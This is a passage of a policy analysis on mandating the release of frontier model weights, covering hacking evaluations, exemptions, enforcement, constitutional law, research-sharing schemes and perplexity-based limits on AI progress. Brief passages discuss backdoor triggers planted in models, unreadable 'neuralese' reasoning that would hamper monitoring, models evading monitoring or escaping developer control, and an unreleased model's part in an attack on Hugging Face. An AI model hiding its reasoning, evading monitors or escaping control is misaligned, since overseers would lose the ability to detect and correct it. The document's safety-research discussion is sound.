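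Newer closed models are even stronger. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with good security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in the summer, never did. An NCSC official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* says this doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

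The institute tested these models with their hacking safeguards switched off, so the results show roughly what anybody could do with the published weights, not what OpenAI's customers can do.

Some developers have also held back models they thought too dangerous to sell widely. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in the spring of 2026 because of the risk of cyberattacks, according to iPress.ua's *Британія попереджає про нову еру кібератак на тлі розвитку штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian summary of a Politico story. A mandate without exceptions would have required the company to publish the model.

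Supporters can reasonably reply that if the law works, developers will build fewer dangerous models. Suppose open models trail the frontier by six months, and immediate compulsory release halves the frontier's speed. At first the public gets stronger models than it otherwise would. After a year, the published frontier has advanced only as far as open models would have without the law. From then on, criminals have weaker models than they would have had. But if the law slows the frontier by only a tenth, reaching that point takes five years, and if publication speeds the field up, that point never comes. The extra danger comes at the start, when developers must publish models they have already built.

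### The bills that would let government block a model

Congress is considering giving the government the power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, that would do this and set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to test advanced models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any release. If one of these bills passed alongside a release mandate with no exceptions, the government could order a developer to withhold a model that the mandate required it to publish.

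A fourth proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would pause advanced AI development until a new government department had staff and safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. During the pause, nobody could deploy an unreleased system. A duty to publish a model when its training ended would directly contradict this, but a duty that began with its first sale would not, because no new models would go on sale.

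The White House runs a voluntary safety review of frontier models, but MacCarthy notes that it apparently excludes open-weight ones. If that exclusion stayed in place under compulsory release, a developer could argue that a model it had to publish no longer needed a review. MacCarthy wants the government to review open models on the same terms as closed ones and ban those that fail.

### Would a safety exemption empty the rule?

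The rule could exempt the strongest models when publishing them would be dangerous, but every developer would then ask for an exemption because of the money at stake. In the earlier example, an exemption that let the developer sell model B exclusively for a full year instead of 180 days would be worth $1.48 billion.

Many developers would have a plausible case for an exemption, since a model can be safe enough to sell behind safeguards and still too dangerous to publish. The Zero Energy results suggest that OpenAI's best models are already in this position. The exemption would also give developers a reason to build models dangerous enough to qualify, because they could keep a model that was slightly too good at hacking closed and continue charging a premium for it, but would have to publish a safer one.

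Someone other than the developer would have to decide whether a model was too dangerous to publish, and the standard would have to be hard to meet. Lawmakers could borrow the one in Anthropic's draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that grave harm was predictable and imminent. Grave harm means more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or badly hurt, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. A release mandate could instead require the developer to prove the danger before withholding a model.

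A developer relying on the 2026 trial would probably have lost such a case on biology for the models of mid-2025, but the makers of today's best models might well win one on hacking. Baker Botts notes that the incidents that leading developers have recently disclosed involved neither $1 billion in damage nor widespread deaths. A judge who wanted proof of past harm would therefore refuse nearly every request, while one who accepted test results would grant many.

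Making the exemption temporary doesn't help much. Seger and colleagues thought some models might become safe to publish later, as society's defences improved, so an exemption could end when freely available models reached the same ability. For hacking ability, that would take four to seven months on current estimates. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, so an exemption of that length could cover most of a model's commercial life.

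A stricter version would forbid developers to sell any model too dangerous to publish. A company that claimed the exemption would then lose its income from that model, so the false claims would stop. Developers would instead be tempted to play down the danger, so the government would need outside testers with full access to the model. The public would also lose models that are useful and reasonably safe with safeguards, including those that defenders rely on to prepare. For the most capable models, such a law would amount to a ban on sale, which is close to what the bills in Congress would already allow.

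## Could the requirement be enforced, and would it be lawful?

A developer that couldn't get a safety exemption would look for another way around the law. It could keep its models just outside the law's scope or publish less than the law required, and it would probably sue.

### Where to draw the line

The European Union and California already impose extra duties on developers of the largest AI models, and New York will do so from January 2027, but none of these laws requires developers to publish model weights.

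| Law | Computing used in training | Other tests | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Regulators can add models below the line | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 operations | The same revenue test | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

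New York's legislature first defined the companies it wanted to regulate by how much they spent on computing. When the governor signed the act, lawmakers agreed to use revenue instead, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the new revenue threshold is the same as California's.

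Revenue is easy to check because it appears in a company's accounts, but the cost of a training run depends on how the developer prices its chips. Google designs its own and could charge its AI division roughly what they cost to make, while a start-up renting the same capacity also pays a cloud company's profit margin. The same run could therefore fall below a cost threshold at Google and above it at the start-up. But a release mandate couldn't rely on revenue alone, because a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell would be exempt.

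A cost threshold goes out of date more slowly than a computing threshold. If costs rise 3.5-fold a year and computing fivefold, as Epoch AI estimates, a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing each year. After three years, a $1 billion threshold would allow almost three times as much computing without any amendment. Neither threshold would keep up with the frontier for long. Lawmakers could tie the threshold to the previous year's largest training run, but the regulator would then have to know about unannounced runs.

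### Staying below the line

A developer could stop a training run at 99% of the threshold and lose almost no quality. The threshold would then act mostly as a cap on size, as in the earlier $1.5 billion example.

A developer could also split the training, with one company using 6 × 10^25 operations and an affiliate continuing with another 6 × 10^25. California's law prevents this by counting later fine-tuning and other major changes towards the total. The AI Act's preamble also counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data.

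A release mandate could go further and count shared work in full towards every model that used it. OpenAI could then no longer lower a model's total by spreading the cost of its experiments over more models. The rule would also cover small models made by large companies, so the law would need a minimum size for the final training run.

Distillation is harder to deal with, because a developer can keep its large model private and sell a smaller model distilled from it. New York's bill, as the legislature first passed it, treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. A release mandate with a similar clause would make the developer publish the distilled model, but the original would remain private unless the law covered internal models.

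Training abroad would help a developer avoid a release mandate only if the mandate depended on where training happened. The RAISE Act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A release mandate with that wording would cover a model trained in Abu Dhabi as soon as its developer offered it to New Yorkers. A foreign laboratory that sold nothing in America could ignore it.

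### Models that never go on sale

A duty to publish a model once it is first sold is easy to enforce because sales are public, but it misses models that developers use only internally. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state government summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. Officials receive the summaries in confidence, which a developer will accept much more readily than publication.

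If the duty began when training ended, a developer could keep updating a model indefinitely and say that training hadn't finished. A more reliable trigger would be a fixed time after the total computing used in training passes the threshold, or the first use of the model for anything other than testing.

The regulator would still have to find out about the run. An Nvidia H100 chip, a common type in 2024, does about 10^15 operations a second at its advertised speed and perhaps 40% of that in training. Reaching 10^26 operations would take 30,000 of them about three months. The owner of the building would notice a run that size, and the law could require cloud companies to report it. But a data centre full of busy chips might be training one large model, running thousands of experiments or answering customers' questions. To tell these apart, an inspector would need the records of individual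 computing jobs.

Employees would also know if their company hid a model. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers as a way to learn about risky decisions inside closed companies. Such protection would probably be the cheapest way to discover a hidden model.

### Checking that a release is complete

Weights are the easiest part to check. The developer could register a digital fingerprint of the file when it began selling the model, and the regulator could check that the published file matches it. The regulator could also ask the published model and the commercial service the same questions and compare their answers.

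Some differences would be legitimate, because a commercial service includes more than the model's weights. Nobel and colleagues divide an AI system into seven components: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model), operational controls and records, and the people who build it. A developer that published the weights and code could still sell a better service than anyone else by keeping its prompts and controls private.

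Training methods are harder to check. Repeating the whole run would prove that the published recipe works, but it could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Inspectors could instead repeat short stretches of it. Developers save copies of a model during training, so an inspector could start from one copy, follow the published recipe and see whether the result matches the next copy.

If the training run has 10,000 stretches and the developer has misdescribed 5% of them, repeating 60 stretches chosen at random would catch at least one of those about 95% of the time. This would cost 0.6% as much as the original run, or $3 million for a $500 million model. The results would never match exactly, because large groups of chips don't repeat calculations perfectly, so the inspector would have to decide how much difference to allow. The inspector would also need the training data, even if the law let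 the developer keep it from the public.

This test would catch a false recipe, but it wouldn't reveal what the developer had learned from failed experiments, which may be more valuable than the recipe itself. A developer could describe every step accurately without explaining why it chose that step over the alternatives. The regulator would need experiment logs and interviews with researchers to find such omissions.

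The enforcing agency would also need enough staff to deal with secrecy claims. A 2018 Oregon law makes drug companies report on steep price rises and lets them mark parts of their reports as trade secrets. The federal appeals court ruling in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (Ninth Circuit, 2025) records that by May 2020 the companies had claimed 4,865 trade secrets in 1,112 reports. The state may publish them if the public interest requires it, but it hadn't published any.

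### Whether a fine would be enough

A developer that can't avoid the rule can still break it and pay. Qiu and colleagues model this choice for a rule that sets a minimum level of openness and penalises developers who fall below it. If the developer chooses openness ω, between 0 and 1, it earns

(εω + δ(1 − ω)) · q₁ − ωq₀ − c(1 − ω) · q₁ − fine

Here q₀ is the quality of the developer's model and q₁ is its quality after another company has adapted it. The developer's share of the revenue is δ, its reputational gain from openness is ε, and c is the cost of hosting. Documenting and releasing an open model also costs ωq₀.

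Suppose a model has quality 1, the developer's share is fixed at half, ε is 0.15 and c is 0.01. (In the full version, the two companies bargain over the share, and the rule affects the bargain.) A developer that keeps the model closed earns 0.49. If the rule requires 30% openness, complying leaves the developer with 0.13, so it complies only if the fine is above 0.36, and then it opens exactly 30%. If the rule requires more than about 40%, complying loses money, so the developer stays closed and pays the fine, or withdraws the model if the fine exceeds 0.49.

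The example probably sets the cost of release too high, since uploading a file is cheap. Qiu and colleagues also studied legal exemptions that reward openness, not a duty to publish, and they assumed the model was already built. Still, their warning that developers of strong models may treat penalties as a business expense applies to a mandate. Model B in the earlier example earned $8 million a day, so New York's $3 million fine would cost its developer nine hours of sales. A European fine of 3% of annual revenue would do more. For Anthropic, which was taking in $68 billion a year at its pace in the third quarter of 2026, the fine would be about $2 billion, but the company kept more than five times that from six months of sales. A mandate would need much larger fines or a power to stop sales.

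Stopping sales wouldn't bother supporters who want fewer large models. It also wouldn't stop the developer from using the model internally.

### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that this protection can extend to trade secrets.

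Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency safety data before it could sell its pesticides. The agency could use the data to judge rivals' applications and could disclose some of it. Whether this was a taking, the Court held, depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data. Before October 1972 the law did not guarantee secrecy, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of it. Between then and September 1978 the law guaranteed protection for data marked as trade secrets, and breaking that guarantee could be a taking. After that, companies knew in advance from a new law what the agency would do with their data. The Court said that giving up data on those terms, in return for permission to sell pesticides, "can hardly be called a taking".

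A release mandate would be easiest to defend legally for models that developers began training after it passed, and harder for older ones. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, makes this point about a California law that requires summaries of training data for models released since 2022. A state can make disclosure a condition of selling in its market, but a company can't undo sales it has already made.

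Advance notice may not be enough without a real benefit in return. The pesticide law gave companies ten years of exclusive use of their data on new active ingredients, and it mostly kept manufacturing processes out of public view. A release mandate would offer a few months of exclusive use, or none, and would require developers to publish the manufacturing process.

In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies report the ingredients of each brand and let the state publish them if that might help public health. The companies had guarded their recipes for decades, and publication would have destroyed the recipes' value. The lead opinion didn't consider permission to sell cigarettes in Massachusetts a sufficient benefit in return. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Supreme Court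 likewise held that selling produce is not a special government benefit, and distinguished it from selling dangerous pesticides.

More recent decisions have been more favorable to disclosure. In the Oregon case, the Ninth Circuit weighed the economic loss, the company's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action, and found that none of them supported the drug companies' challenge to the law as a whole. One judge disagreed with the rest of the decision but accepted this part because Oregon had long allowed officials to disclose trade secrets in the public interest. PhRMA (2026), the drug makers' trade association, says in its petition to the Supreme Court that the ruling means drug makers can never bring such a claim. In June, the justices asked the federal government for its opinion on whether to take the case (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views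 On Drug Pricing Law*).

The first test for AI is California's law on training data. xAI called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law, though Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that this didn't settle whether the law was constitutional. Appeal judges also seemed sceptical of xAI's challenge at a hearing on 18 November, according to Atkins's *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (2026). Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) found no decision as of 28 November.

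A win for California would give a release mandate only limited support, because the state's law asks only for a high-level summary. Hattingh doubts that anything so general would reveal a valuable secret, and says companies can more easily claim secrecy for specific instructions that a competitor could copy, such as a recipe. Weights and training code are also specific and could be copied by a competitor. Hattingh notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempt trade secrets altogether.

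The Constitution does allow takings, but the government has to pay for them. In *Monsanto*, the Court refused to block the law because the company could sue for compensation afterwards. If a court found that a mandate took Anthropic's models, the government could owe many billions of dollars.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts are most lenient when a law requires a company to state plain facts about what it sells, and strictest when a law compels noncommercial speech.

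It is unsettled whether the First Amendment protects model weights. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think it probably protects algorithms but not weights. They rely partly on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about encryption software, in which the appeals court distinguished code that people read from code that only instructs a machine. *Bernstein* isn't binding, and Nobel and colleagues regard the question as open. Both papers discuss free speech in relation to laws that restrict publication. If weights aren't speech, developers also can't object on free-speech grounds to a law that requires them to publish weights.

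Training details are speech, because somebody has to write them. The Ninth Circuit upheld Oregon's reporting requirement partly because it helped drug buyers bargain, and the court noted that satisfying curiosity would not have been a strong enough reason. Ending the race is a stronger reason than curiosity, but it has little to do with informing customers. A legislature would do better to stress the outside safety research that publication allows.

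The details the law asked for would also matter. The dissenting judge objected to making drug companies explain their pricing strategy, and requiring developers to justify their research choices would invite the same objection. In November the court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but it temporarily blocked a requirement to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. A legally safer law would ask for existing files and logs. It could also have developers submit these to an agency for publication, since courts have treated publication by the state as less of a burden on speech.

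### Who owns the weights

Copyright normally continues after publication, so if a developer holds copyright in its weights, it could publish them as required and still stop others from selling the model. To prevent this, the law would also have to impose a licence, as American copyright law already does for some uses of recorded songs.

It isn't clear that anyone owns copyright in a model's weights. American copyright law requires a human author, and a training algorithm sets the weights. A developer could argue that its staff shaped the result by choosing the data and the training method, but no American court has squarely decided this. Without copyright, the developer's main protection is secrecy, which publication would end, and that makes the takings claim stronger.

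Publishing a model could also expose its developer to copyright claims. Nobel and colleagues cite research in which users extracted near-copies of training material from open models, and they note that openness about training data helps opponents sue. A government that compelled release would probably have to protect developers from these lawsuits, and that would weaken the claims of authors whose work was used in training.

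### Europe

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects property and requires fair compensation when the state takes it. Where a law only restricts how owners use their property, courts ask whether the restriction is proportionate to its purpose. The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets allows laws that make companies disclose secrets to the public in the public interest, so it wouldn't block a mandate by itself. Proportionality would be the harder test, because a developer could argue that a milder rule would achieve the same purpose.

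European competition law has forced some sharing. In 2007 an EU court upheld an order that made Microsoft give rivals the information they needed to connect their servers to Windows. But Microsoft had abused a dominant position, and it didn't have to hand over its source code.

The AI Act rewards openness but doesn't require it. Nobel and colleagues criticize it for exempting many open models from transparency duties even if their developers keep the training data private. The exemption doesn't cover the largest models, which the Act classifies as posing systemic risk, so the Act gives developers the least reason to open the models that a release mandate would target.

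### The designs most likely to survive

If the government paid developers for the release, that would answer the takings objection but bring back the incentive the mandate is meant to remove. In the earlier example, a year's exclusive sales of model B brought in $2.92 billion, for a profit of $0.92 billion. A government that published the model at launch and paid its full market value would leave the developer with the same profit and the same reason to build B instead of A. If it offered only the $2 billion cost, the incentive would disappear, but a court might not consider that just compensation, and a leading developer wouldn't accept it voluntarily.

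A condition on public contracts is legally safer, because no company has to sell to the government. Nobel and colleagues suggest using public purchasing to favour more open systems. Drug companies went to court over price negotiations with Medicare, the federal health programme for older people. Appeals courts held that taking part was voluntary, and in May the Supreme Court declined to hear six of the companies' petitions, according to *High Court Spurns Pharma Challenges To IRA Drug Price Talks* (McKay, 2026). The Court's refusal sets no precedent. Medicare buys a large share of America's drugs, but an AI developer with enough private customers could turn down the government's business and keep its models closed.

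A licence comes closest to the arrangement the Supreme Court accepted in *Monsanto*. If developers needed a licence to begin a training run above the threshold, and publication was a condition of the licence, they would know the terms before spending anything. The duty would also cover models they never sold. The bills that would let a regulator block releases are a step towards licensing, but they would not require permission to train.

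*Horne* suggests that the government would have to show that large AI models are dangerous products, like pesticides, rather than ordinary ones, like raisins. It could cite the models' hacking abilities, but developers would then ask why it wanted everyone to have such dangerous models.

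## Would a weaker sharing rule have the same effect?

A government could try to calm the race by requiring developers to share their research, let rivals use their models, or publish smaller or older models instead of their frontier ones. Proposals from 2025 and 2026 cover all three options. They carry less risk of misuse than a mandate to release frontier weights, but most still leave developers with a reason to race for the lead.

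### Publishing the research and guarding the weights

AI 2040, a plan the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, goes furthest. It aims to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040 through a deal between the major powers, according to Axios' *First look*. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its six authors, said AI companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights". The plan calls this total research transparency.

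Frontier research would take place only in data centres that American and Chinese auditors monitor. Code, experiments and the AI models' written reasoning would go into a database that anyone could query. Members of the public could also buy computing time there and experiment on half-trained models, as the companies' own researchers do. The weights, along with some datasets and settings, would go into a separate database that nobody could open. The centres would send out only about a megabyte a second. At that rate, copying out the weights of a model the size of Kimi K3 would take 18 days, even if nothing else used the connection.

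The AI Futures Project argues that a company's main protection against competitors is its better algorithms, so a company that had to share each improvement immediately would have no reason to race for the next. Its example is "neuralese", reasoning in a form people can't read. Today's models do much of their reasoning in readable text, which helps researchers notice misbehaviour. A company might give that up for a stronger model just because it fears a rival will do so first. If all research were public, the company could see that no rival was trying. If it went ahead anyway, it would lose the readable reasoning and have to share the improvement with its rivals.

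According to the project, government audits would do much less than publication. A company could still profit from neuralese, and once it had started, it would have a reason to persuade officials that the danger was small.

Total research transparency comes closer than a release mandate to the complete sharing in Gan's Proposition 3, because it covers research that never ends up in a large model, but the sharing would still be incomplete. The project's "very rough" guess is that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to outsiders under this rule, compared with 47% if auditors publish only edited reports and 14% if researchers and auditors can't leave the site. Some progress is hard to copy, such as huge collections of training exercises or methods designed for particular chips.

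If a lab's methods put it six months ahead and rivals could use two-thirds of them, the lab would keep a two-month lead. By Gan's formula, its chance of beating two evenly matched rivals would be about 37%, compared with 44% with the full six-month lead and 33% with no lead. Sharing two-thirds of the methods would therefore remove most, but not all, of the reason to race for algorithms.

The race for chips would continue. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, notes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that computing power is another big part of America's lead, and that AI 2040 regulates it separately. Without those limits, companies with similar methods would compete mainly by buying more chips, and would keep building the larger models that supporters of a release mandate want to discourage.

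Investment would probably suffer less than under a release mandate, because each company would remain the only seller of its own model. A rival that read the research would still have to train its own version. Judging by OpenAI's 2024 ratio of final training runs to research computing, copying might cost a tenth as much as inventing. That is still far more than the cost of renting servers to run a published model, and the inventor could charge a premium while the rival trained its version. Only a few companies could afford even a tenth of the cost, so they would probably be the ones to benefit.

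The AI Futures Project admits that algorithms would probably reach secret projects outside the agreement, and its main answer is to stop people from inventing new algorithms. It also admits that companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them, because they couldn't hide the results, and that the leading companies and much of the US government would probably oppose the idea. The plan would attract China by offering it American algorithms and time to catch up. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that these concessions are the most likely to put the United States off.

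The METR employee would welcome total transparency but expects something more limited that relies on outside auditors. Current audits show how much that would leave out. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Critics can read this as secrecy, but it also suggests that the AI Futures Project is right about incentives, because Anthropic evidently thinks its findings are valuable to its rivals.

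### Sharing the models that do the research

A forum essay from 2026 proposes a narrower rule, internal model transparency. As soon as a lab began using a model for its own work, it would have to let researchers at other labs use it. The lab would keep the weights, and the public would get no access to the model.

The rule targets the advantage a lab gains by using its best model to build the next one. In the essay's example, Google DeepMind's Gemini earns an A for scientific research and a B− for coding. Anthropic makes a Claude that earns an A− for coding and uses it to build another Claude that earns an A+ for science, overtaking DeepMind in its speciality. If DeepMind could use the same coding Claude, it could combine it with its better scientific data and build a better science model than Anthropic's. Anthropic couldn't match this, since the rule wouldn't give it DeepMind's data. Each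 lab would then prefer to let another lab pay for the best coding model, and progress on such models would slow even without a direct limit on its speed.

Labs already restrict competitors' access to their models. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access because OpenAI staff were using Claude Code shortly before the launch of GPT-5. In a forum post, Whitfill predicts that companies will keep their best models for internal use and sell much weaker ones. Internal model transparency would cover those private models from the first day of use.

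The essay concedes that the rule would probably speed up AI progress in the short term, by bringing lagging firms back into the race. Suppose a new coding model makes research 20% faster, and two other labs of the same size have nothing comparable. The three labs together make about 7% more progress if only the owner can use the model, and 20% more if all three can. The labs would have to cut the improvement in their tools by two-thirds to cancel out the gain from sharing. That gain would be smaller if the rivals' own tools were nearly as good, as they often are among the leaders.

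Companies would also keep some of their incentive to build coding models, because customers pay so much for them. Anthropic might build the next Claude for the sales alone. The rule would do little harm to investment, because companies would keep their customers and gain their rivals as customers.

This rule would be easier to enforce than full research transparency, since an inspector would only have to check that other labs could use the same models a lab uses itself. But a lab could give its rivals a weakened version or charge them an absurdly high price. Whitfill points out that OpenAI already hides its models' full reasoning so that competitors can't train on it, and a lab under this rule would want to do the same.

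Chinese labs would not have to follow an American version of the rule, so they could go on automating research while American labs gave up some of their lead. But more people would see dangerous models early. According to the essay, safety teams at rival labs might have found the problems with OpenAI's unreleased model before it took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Two other ideas deal with the same advantage differently. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2026) quotes, argued in June 2026 that if the leading lab wants a slowdown, it should make sure it can't use its own best model for frontier research, while others still can. This would remove the research advantage of being first altogether, and perhaps create an advantage in being second. (Howard doesn't want a slowdown, and made the suggestion to show what he thinks Anthropic should do if it means what it says.)

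According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei asked Congress in November to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. It released Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 only 48 days apart, so under the longer rule a lab might often finish another model before it could use the last one for development. The lab's researchers would always use tools two or three months old, which would hold them back more as models improved faster.

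Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the 14-day wait. The company also decides what counts as safety research, which the rule exempts. A law with outside inspectors would solve some of these problems, but the inspectors would have to judge what each experiment was for. Internal model transparency wouldn't require that judgment, because rivals could use the model for any purpose.

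### Releases that leave the best model private

Other proposals would have developers publish weights, but not those of the models that earn them money. In October 2025, Upadhyay and colleagues proposed requiring a small "analog" of each frontier model, with between 0.5% and 5% as many parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Developers would train the analog on the same data as the large model, then distil the large model into it, and publish the analog with the scripts and a general description of the data.

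The analog is meant to let outsiders do safety research. In one experiment the paper describes, researchers planted a hidden trigger that made models misbehave almost every time. They learned a correction on a model with half a billion parameters and applied it to one with three billion, where the misbehaviour fell below 5%. If corrections always carried over like this, outsiders could develop them on the analog and the developer could apply them to the original.

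The evidence doesn't yet cover the difference in model size that the proposal involves. In the experiments that moved such corrections between models, the larger model had at most eight times as many parameters as the smaller, whereas an analog would be 20 to 200 times smaller than its original. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviour may appear only in the largest models, and they call for more research on how well the corrections transfer.

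Publishing only an analog would leave the race almost untouched. Upadhyay and colleagues want the analog to be too weak to compete with the original, so the developer would keep its customers, its lead and its reason to build something larger. They compare the rule to the disclosures that help generic drug makers, which is slightly odd because a generic drug does replace the original. They estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000, roughly 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. Rivals would learn something about the developer's architecture, but little that would save them much research.

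An analog could make the race less dangerous without slowing it, if outsiders found fixes that developers then used. In Gan's terms, safety research would become more productive while the contest stayed the same, so labs might give up some of the extra safety to go faster.

The Manhattan Institute plan of October 2026 would release stronger models, but only from companies that agreed to it. In return for protection from antitrust law, which would let them work with rivals on safety and preventing theft, labs would commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a regular schedule. Independent evaluators would have to clear each model first. Labs want this protection. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that employees of leading developers often blame their lawyers' fear of antitrust claims for the lack of cooperation on security.

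The plan aims to compete with China, whose open-weight models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American models. To win users back, the American releases would have to beat the Chinese models, but the institute also wants them to be safe and not to threaten the companies' intellectual property. It says the range of models that would meet all these conditions is narrow.

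That zone probably lies several months behind the frontier, where free models already exist, so these releases would rarely affect the race. Labs also wouldn't have to accept a release schedule that did affect it. The trade might even make a lead more valuable, because labs that worked together against distillation would make it harder for followers to catch up.

Lawmakers could keep the duty to publish everything but allow a long delay, such as a year. By then, free models would usually be better than the published one, so the rule would do little to end the race. The training details might still include something new, although the leading rivals would probably have worked out most of it themselves. Misuse would hardly increase, since criminals could already download something as strong. Outside researchers would get a full account of how a once-leading model was made, which is useful for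 safety research and for history.

### Limiting the pace directly

Every rule so far is meant to change what developers want. A government or a group of labs could also agree on how far developers may go, as under the common rule in Gan's model. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to Fortune (2026).

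Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a specific limit on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers first train a model to predict text, which is called pretraining, and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results on tasks. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text, and lower is better. On a test made from OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among about 2.7 equally likely tokens. OpenAI's models started producing groundbreaking mathematics at 0.76, or about 2.1 tokens.

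Pachocki expects more surprises at around 0.68 to 0.70. He thinks AI could bring a burst of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than monitoring can improve. He wants developers to agree not to pass a set level until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed limits that would rise as safeguards improved. They argued for shared rules in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* because the company's September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

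Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity alone would make a poor limit. His main example, as IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports it, compares four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where higher is better.

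| Model | Pretraining loss (log-perplexity) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Perplexity doesn't capture the gains from GPT-4o to o3, which came from reinforcement learning. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the stronger o3. Kaplan also warns that such a limit would push labs toward reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misbehaviour. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed training exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Pachocki had already listed the effect of reinforcement learning as a weakness of his measure, so he and Kaplan mostly disagree about how far to rely on it.

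Kaplan would add tests of finished models, measures of how well models evade monitoring and how much they speed up research, auditors inside each company, and a waiting period before internal use. He also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A release mandate that used California's threshold would not have covered most of them.

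A developer could cheat on a perplexity limit, too. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, so it would pass any limit. Auditors would catch something that crude, but they might miss subtler tricks. Larsen, Lifland and Westover, who work with the AI Futures Project, still support the limit as a start.

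Larsen and colleagues worry more about algorithms. A lab that had reached the limit would still gain by finding better methods and saving them up. If better methods halved the computing needed to train a model each year, a lab that waited a year could train as if it had twice as many chips. Every lab would be ready to make such a jump at the same moment, and thieves could take the methods in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on algorithms as well.

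Publishing that research would also address the problem, since a lab has little reason to save up methods it must share. But anyone outside the agreement could use those methods straight away. AI 2040 therefore combines limits, sharing and an international deal, and each part depends on the others.

A direct limit has a clear advantage over any sharing rule because it doesn't depend on what developers believe or want. If enforced, it would bind both a lab that sees no danger and a founder who wants glory. But someone has to choose the level and check that developers comply. Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify the milestone for passing the first limit, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

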